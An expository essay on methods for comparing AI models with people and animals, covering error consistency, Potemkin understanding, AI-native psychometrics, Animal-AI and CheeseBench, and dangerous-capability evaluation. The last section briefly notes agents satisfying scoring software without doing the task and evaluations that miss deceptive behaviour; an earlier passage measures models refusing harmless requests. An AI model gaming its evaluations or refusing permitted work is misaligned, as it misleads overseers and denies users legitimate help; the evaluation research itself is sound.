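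The main difficulty with signature tests is obtaining these probabilities. Some psychologists long took the distance effect as a sign of a mental order, while others assumed that reward models could produce it too. The effect became informative only when Lazareva and colleagues fitted reward models and found that they did not produce it. For a newly designed AI system, a researcher may have no list of rival processes, let alone predictions from each. An unexpected error pattern then shows that the current explanation is wrong without suggesting a better one.

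### Comparing errors item by item

Researchers can compare two systems' mistakes without a theory of either. Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Accurate systems will often agree by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

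If two systems are each 80 per cent accurate, their expected agreement by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 70 per cent of items, κ = 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. If they agree on 95 per cent, κ = 0.27/0.32, or about 0.84. On a test of 1,000 items, each system makes 200 mistakes in both cases, but they share 50 of these in the first case and 175 in the second. Chance alone would give 40 shared mistakes.

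Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers and people on the same pictures. Networks with different architectures made similar mistakes to one another, as did different people, but the mistakes of networks and people overlapped little more than expected by chance. A recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system made much the same errors as a standard network. These networks are now old, and the study tested only images.

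Language models also make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option test, models that picked wrong options at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. This measure separates matching wrong answers from different ones, whereas κ counts any two wrong answers as agreement.

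A positive κ does not establish a shared process, because the expected agreement assumes that all items are equally hard. Two unrelated systems can fail on the same items because those items are difficult, as blurred pictures are for almost any visual system. Suppose that two such systems each get every item right in the easy half of a test and 60 per cent right in the hard half, so that each scores 80 per cent. Their observed agreement will be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.76, which gives a κ of 0.25.

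Differences in accuracy also limit how high κ can be. If one system scores 80 per cent and the other 95, they must disagree on at least 15 per cent of items. The agreement expected by chance is 0.77, so κ can't exceed 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35. A low κ between a strong model and an average person may therefore partly reflect the gap in their scores. Comparisons of κ are safest between pairs with similar accuracy on the same items.

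### Potemkin understanding

The kinds of mistakes a system makes also affect how long a test has to be. Suppose pupils make only two mistakes about prime numbers: some think every odd number is prime, and others think 2 is not. A teacher can then catch both groups with two questions, by asking whether 9 and 2 are prime. A program that has memorised the primes below 100 will answer both correctly but fail on 101.

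Marina Mancoridis and colleagues formalised this argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They define an interpretation of a concept as a function that classifies every possible example as fitting the concept or not. A set of questions is a keystone set if, of all the interpretations people might hold, only the correct one gives the right answer to every question. A person who answers them all correctly must then understand the concept. If a model can hold interpretations that no person would, the same answers do not show that it understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call it Potemkin understanding when a model answers the keystone questions correctly but misunderstands the concept.

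"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, in which a correct definition counted as evidence of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. On a scale where 0 means no failures and 1 means chance performance, their failure rate was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 each for generating and editing them. For yes-or-no classification, 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers on about 28 per cent of items. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not.

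These figures support the theory only if people who define a concept correctly rarely misapply it. But students can recite a definition and still misapply it. To show that the failures are peculiar to models, a researcher would have to give the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly and find that they rarely failed. Some of the tasks also have auxiliary demands, so a bad rhyme, for example, may reflect tokenization more than a misunderstanding of rhyme schemes. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, and newer ones may do better.

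Examiners have shortened tests for people by learning which mistakes people make. If a model makes different mistakes, its correct answers on such a test are weak evidence that it has the ability being tested. An examiner could check whether this is a problem by giving both groups a much longer test and seeing whether models that pass the short version do as well on the remaining questions as people who pass it.

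## Tests designed for comparing unlike systems

A test for people may not work on AI models, so researchers have tried writing new tests for models, putting every system in the same task environment, and describing each task by what it demands. Each approach drops some assumptions about the test-takers and keeps others.

### Instruments written for AI models

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores on human tests are poor evidence of human-like traits in AI. The paper compares using these tests on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Test makers estimate a psychological test's item parameters from a particular population, and those parameters may not hold for a language model.

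They see a similar problem in treating a benchmark as a measure of general intelligence. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so improving a model's law score by ten percentage points raises its total by about 1.3 points, while the same improvement in chemistry adds only 0.2. The law gain is larger because the test has more law questions, so it doesn't show that the legal training produced six times as much general intelligence.

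Sühr and colleagues list four problems that makers of AI-specific tests would have to solve. Test makers must decide whether a model counts as one test-taker or as a population, since it can answer under many personas. They need a representative sample of models, many of which are closely related. New models appear so quickly that it may be impossible to define a stable population. Finally, test makers have to find traits worth measuring, because anxiety may not be a meaningful trait in a language model, and some traits that distinguish models may have no human counterpart. AI researchers have one advantage over psychologists, since they can train several models on the same material before testing them.

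The computer scientist Moritz Hardt takes a more favourable view of benchmarks. In his view, they serve mainly to rank models so that researchers can see which methods work. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking, but point out that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Language models from different developers do not meet this condition, and a model and a person are even further from meeting it, so this defence of benchmarks is weakest for unlike systems.

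A human test might also be worth using on models because of what it predicts. If scores on a test of persistence predict which models will abandon long tasks, a developer can use the test even if its factor structure in models is nothing like the human one. Researchers also have decades of evidence about what human tests predict in people, which gives them specific predictions to check in models. Sühr and colleagues allow for this approach, and would want a claim about machine intelligence to rest on correlations with the things that accompany intelligence in people, not only on correlations with other AI benchmarks that may share the same faults.

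Such evidence has to be gathered separately for each test, and it may not be found, as with the tests of sexism and racism that failed to match models' behaviour. Even a test that predicts well in both groups may not allow a comparison between them. Suppose people who score 60 complete 50 per cent of a set of practical tasks, while models that score 60 complete 30 per cent. The score could still be a good guide to performance within each group, but a person and a model with equal scores would not be equally able.

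Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, tried to build a questionnaire around traits that models actually have. He wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Factor analysis produced five traits, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scales were highly reliable, and the factors were almost the same in both halves of the data.

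To check these self-descriptions against behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to everyday requests. Three AI models rated the answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Across the 25 models, the people's ratings correlated on average at 0.51 with the AI ratings, but at only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. For guardedness, which people rated most consistently, the correlation with self-description was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description, for example, was slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation with self-description, at 0.40, although with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described verbosity was also almost unrelated to how many words a model wrote.

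Earlier gaps between questionnaires and behaviour may have arisen because researchers asked models about human traits. That explanation does not work here, so writing items that suit models better is not enough. Testers can avoid self-description by rating behaviour directly, but they still need to choose the raters carefully. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI raters' judgements and at 0.18 with people's, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. A developer who had checked that scale only against AI raters would probably have approved it.

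An instrument written for models must also work the same way across different kinds of model. Four of Contreras's factors changed little when he left out any one developer's models. But when he left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, where 0.95 counts as equivalent. Verbosity may therefore not be the same trait in OpenAI's models as in the others.

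### One arena for agents and children

Animal-AI is a simulated arena containing food, walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks, in which researchers can recreate laboratory tasks used to test animals. For a 2019 competition, its makers prepared 300 such tasks in ten levels of increasing difficulty. Developers received the arena and its objects but had to train their agents without seeing the tasks. Most agents used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

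Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks into an online game for children aged 6 to 10. They compared 52 children with 30 agents, after excluding any child or agent that failed too many of the simplest tasks. This screening was sensible because a test-taker who cannot steer towards visible food will fail the other tasks too.

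The children earned an average of 61 per cent of the available points and the agents 34 per cent. The two groups did not differ reliably at the first two levels, where the food was in plain view, but the children did better at all the others. On one simple navigation task, changing the colours of the walls and floor significantly changed the agents' scores. Voudouris and colleagues suspected that the agents were relying on irrelevant features, whereas the children coped with such changes.

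Testing children and AI agents in the same arena does not equalise auxiliary demands. The children used arrow keys and had twice as long per task as the agents because their reactions were slower. Their scores were related to their experience with video games but not clearly to their age, so some of the lower scores may reflect unfamiliar controls. The agents did not have to learn keyboard controls and had usually trained in the arena for a long time. These differences make the size of the gap between the children and the agents hard to interpret, but they matter less for the finding that the children could solve these tasks, since at least six children passed every one of them.

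The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, earned 49.0 and 48.8 per cent of the points. Both totals were at the 22nd percentile of the children's, meaning that about a fifth of the children did worse. Their percentiles on individual levels were very different:

| Level | Ironbar | Trrrrr |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food in an open arena | 97th | 46th |
| Choosing between visible rewards | 38th | 72nd |
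| Familiar tasks with new colours | 1st | 18th |
| Food that disappears behind an object | 25th | 0th |
| All ten levels | 22nd | 22nd |

Each level contained only four tasks, so these percentiles are rough. Trrrrr's results also varied within a level. It solved one Y-shaped maze with the food inside the Y, but failed a similar maze with the agent and the food swapped. A child who understood how to walk round a barrier would be unlikely to find one of these mazes easy and the other impossible.

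Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, added a baseline agent that follows a few hand-written rules. It heads for food that it detects in front of it and turns at random when it gets stuck. This agent would have come 27th of 64 in the competition. Dreamer-v3, an advanced learning system, would have come 25th, even though it had practised on one version of every task. A middling total on this test is therefore no evidence that an agent keeps track of hidden objects or understands tools. In a separate experiment, Dreamer-v3 was better at pressing a button for food if its training had begun with the button directly in front of it, so an agent that fails such a task may only have lacked a suitable starting point in training.

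Researchers later tested language models in the same arena. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) reports that the children did better overall than the language models, which never outperformed the ten best competition agents. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result describes only one generation of them.

### Rodent tasks in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) converts nine laboratory tasks for rats and mice into text. The model sees a maze or chamber as a grid of characters and can move forward, turn or stay still. The instructions are the same for all nine tasks and do not mention the goal, which the model has to discover from rewards. Of 13 language models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, succeeding in 86.7 per cent of trials on average. The figure was 78.9 per cent for rodents and 38 per cent for an agent that moved at random.

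No rodent took CheeseBench, so the benchmark does not show that Opus 4.7 outperforms a rat at these tasks. Bugaud estimated the rodent figure from published learning curves, mostly for animals near the end of several training sessions, and converted measures such as swimming distance into success rates. For the shock-escape task, he used a 70 per cent success rate from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, although inactive rats managed only about 53 per cent.

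The models' scores are also biased upward. Bugaud showed each model the tasks in three visual layouts and counted only the best result on each task. The leading commercial models had ten trials per layout. If a model's true success rate were 70 per cent in every layout, the best of its three results would average about 82 per cent by chance. Bugaud reports that using only the standard layout lowers the scores by 5 to 15 points. That would put Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 per cent, a range that includes the rodent estimate.

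Some of the tasks make different demands when they are presented as text. In the original water maze, a mouse must find a platform hidden under the surface and remember where it is. In CheeseBench, the platform appears as a symbol on the grid, and a simple search program that reads the grid finds it every time. A language model could therefore pass by recognising the symbol, without learning the location.

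The individual results are more informative than the average. In the radial arm maze, a test-taker must collect food from four of eight arms and keep track of where it has been. No model with downloadable parameters succeeded in more than 10 per cent of trials, but Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial. The order was almost reversed in the shuttle box, where the test-taker must cross to another compartment when a signal warns of a shock. An older downloadable model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, avoided the shock in 95 per cent of trials, while most of the commercial models avoided it in only 10 to 40 per cent. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have worked did best, avoiding the shock in every trial, although it never solved a maze.

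Bugaud suggests that the commercial models may be too cautious about acting early, but he has not tested this. One model's average also ranged from 20 to 57 per cent depending on interface settings, such as how many moves it had to choose at once. Bugaud rightly concludes that the benchmark evaluates a model together with its interface. Its scores therefore cannot be used to place models and rodents on a common scale of memory or learning.

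### Rating what a task demands

A different approach is to describe the tasks more carefully, without relying on any group of test-takers. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates performance, such as the share of mazes an agent solves, from capability, such as the largest maze it can reliably solve. An agent that can solve mazes up to 10 squares wide, but no larger, will score 50 per cent on a test in which half the mazes are that small, and 80 per cent if four fifths are. Its capability is 10 in both cases. Burden argues that the main purpose of evaluation is to predict what a system will do outside the test, and that capabilities are a better basis for that prediction than a success rate.

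Most tasks make several demands at once. An analyst can rate each task on a number of scales, such as knowledge and reasoning, and give each system a capability on the same scales. In a simple version, the chance of success is

P(success) = Π 1 / (1 + e^−(cₖ − dₖ)),

where cₖ is the system's capability on scale k, dₖ is the task's demand on that scale, and Π means that the values for all the scales are multiplied together. Multiplying them assumes that great knowledge cannot make up for poor reasoning.

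Suppose model A has a capability of 4 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, and model B has 3 and 4. A task demands 2 in knowledge and 4 in reasoning. A's chance of success is 0.88 × 0.27, or 24 per cent, and B's is 0.73 × 0.50, or 37 per cent. On a second task with the two demands exchanged, A's chance is 37 per cent and B's is 24 per cent. On a test with equal numbers of both tasks, the models will tie at about 30 per cent. But an analyst who knows their capabilities can predict that B will do better on a new test made up mostly of tasks like the first.

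The analyst estimates a system's capabilities by looking for the values that best reproduce its successes and failures on tasks whose demands are known. The measurement layouts of Burden and colleagues and the demand scales that Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025 both use this method, with more elaborate calculations than the one above.

Item response theory estimates an item's difficulty from which test-takers fail it, whereas demand ratings are based on the task itself. An analyst can therefore use the ratings to measure a single unusual system without a population of similar ones. Like anchor items, the ratings also put different systems on one scale.

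As with anchor items, the analyst has to assume that the ratings apply equally to every system. The ratings still depend on who writes the scales, even though they don't depend on who takes the test. A person rating the question "How many times does the letter r occur in this word?" would probably rate its reasoning demand very low and might not think of tokenization at all. A subword model that failed the question would then appear to have almost no reasoning ability.

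Animal-AI provides some evidence that tasks that are harder for one kind of system are not always harder for another. Its designers ordered the ten levels by difficulty before testing anyone. The children's average scores fell fairly steadily from the first level to the tenth, with a rank correlation of −0.82 between level and score. The agents' correlation was only −0.38, which is not statistically different from zero with ten levels.

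An analyst can check the ratings by predicting results that were not used to estimate them. The analyst should hold back whole types of task, because predicting more questions of a familiar type is easy, and should examine the errors separately for each architecture. If scales developed with transformers predict a diffusion model's results on new tasks just as accurately, that is good evidence that the ratings carry over. If the predictions are consistently too high for tasks that need exact spelling, the scales have probably left out a demand. Even a successful check covers only the range of tasks included in it, and a dangerous task may involve a demand that none of the harmless ones did.

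### Treating a model as an unfamiliar mind

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell focuses more on how researchers test their explanations than on finding a common scale. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture at the NeurIPS conference, she recommends studying AI systems the way psychologists study babies and animals. She advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in whatever they study, and gives the example of a monkey's apparent smile, which is a sign of terror. She also advises them to design control experiments for rival explanations, vary the test items, and investigate the mechanism behind a success.

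Mitchell illustrates the need for controls with a long dispute about babies. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced when it reached the top. They varied when it bounced, and the infants preferred whichever puppet appeared in the scene with the bouncing. If the climber bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The first group's lead author replied in 2015 that changes to the puppets might have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

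The original researchers had included controls, for instance for a preference for upward movement, but they had not thought of the bouncing until a rival group suggested it. Mitchell thinks this kind of exchange is far too rare in AI research, where many studies report only accuracy on a benchmark.

Her own group looked for the process behind correct answers on ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles. Each puzzle involves one basic concept, such as inside and outside. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, two other reasoning models and people to produce the grid and state the rule. When the grids were correct, the rules were the intended ones about 70 per cent of the time for the models and about 90 per cent for people. The models' other rules were either wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept.

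However, the model may not have used its stated rule to produce the grid. Researchers could test this with a new grid for which the stated rule and the intended rule give different answers. A model that had used its stated rule should give the answer that follows from it. This would turn the explanation into a signature test, so researchers would not need to trust the model's description of itself.

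Mitchell's principles can expose a bad comparison, but they do not produce a score for ranking a baby, a monkey and a language model. Many scientific questions don't require one. But someone deciding whether to release a model has to stop testing and decide at some point, even though there are always more controls to run.

### What a pass and a failure show about dangerous abilities

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute had built the network for such tests. If the controls were sound, the model can carry out the attack. This conclusion hardly depends on whether the model plans as a human hacker does or whether its abilities have the same factor structure as a person's. A tester could draw the same conclusion about a model with a completely new architecture.

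Macphail argued that a single success is enough to show that pigeons have an ability, while a single failure doesn't show that they lack it. This difference matters even more for a new AI architecture, because testers have little experience of which conditions bring out its abilities.

Chance also makes failures harder to interpret, particularly on long tasks. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of 32 steps, and a failure at any step ends the attempt, it will complete the attack only 3.4 per cent of the time and will probably fail ten times out of ten. A model with a 96 per cent chance at each step will succeed in about 27 per cent of attempts. The difference between failing every attempt and a result like Mythos Preview's could therefore come from a small improvement at each step, or from a harness that lets the model correct its mistakes.

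More attempts reduce the effect of chance but not the risk that the test is unsuitable for the model. Suppose that testers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model has the ability and the test suits it, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For a familiar architecture, there may be only a 5 per cent chance that the format or harness prevents the model from succeeding at all. Ten failures then reduce the probability that it has the ability from 50 to about 9 per cent. For an unfamiliar architecture, the chance of an unsuitable test might be 40 per cent, and ten failures would reduce the probability only to about 30 per cent. Even a thousand failures could not bring it below about 29 per cent, because the testers would have to change the test to reduce the remaining doubt about whether it suits the model.

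The same problem affects score thresholds. Suppose no transformer scoring below 40 per cent on a set of chemistry questions has ever been able to plan a dangerous synthesis. A developer may then exempt models below 40 per cent from further testing. But the early Mamba-2 model scored 29 per cent on MMLU when it had to choose between options, although it did about as well as a transformer without the options. If the chemistry test used the same format, a model like Mamba-2 could have the relevant knowledge and still fall below the threshold because of the format. To use the threshold for a new architecture, the developer must show invariance, meaning that scores on the questions relate to the dangerous task in the same way as they do for transformers.

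A success can be just as misleading as a failure. Clever Hans gave thousands of right answers, and an agent may satisfy the scoring software without doing the task, so testers need controls to rule out other explanations for a success. In a hacking test, the tester can often check directly whether the agent reached the protected machine. The agent may have taken a route that the designers did not expect, but an attacker could use that route too. An unexpected route is a bigger concern if it depends on a mistake in the simulation that no real network would contain.

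The conclusion must also stay close to the task. Burden distinguishes two ways a test can fail to generalise. It may not be valid for a new kind of test-taker, and it may not be informative about conditions outside the laboratory. A success that avoids the first problem still faces the second. For example, a model that takes over a simulated network may fail against a real one with people defending it. A tester who makes a broader claim from the success, such as that the model is as capable as a professional hacker, is again making a comparison and needs evidence that the test works the same way for both.

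Although someone can always propose another harness, repeated failures can be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the tests are varied enough. Testers can first check that the model handles the interface by giving it harmless tasks with the same tools, length and answer format. They can then vary the prompts, the memory and the number of attempts, and train the model on similar harmless tasks. If the model does well on the harmless tasks but fails the dangerous one under all these conditions, an unsuitable test becomes a much less likely explanation. This approach follows Bitterman's advice on comparing species, and it can justify releasing a model without proving that the ability is absent. How much variation is enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do.

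In tests of safe behaviour, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass, which is the reverse of tests of ability. A single case of a model giving dangerous instructions under realistic conditions shows that it can do so, but if it refuses a thousand requests, the tester still has to argue that it would refuse the next one. Burden warns that a flawed evaluation can produce too much confidence that a system lacks a trait such as bias or deceptive behaviour. A refusal test developed on one model family may include the kinds of request that those models wrongly complied with and miss the kinds that would work on another family. A perfect score on it would then need the same defence as a failure on the hacking test.
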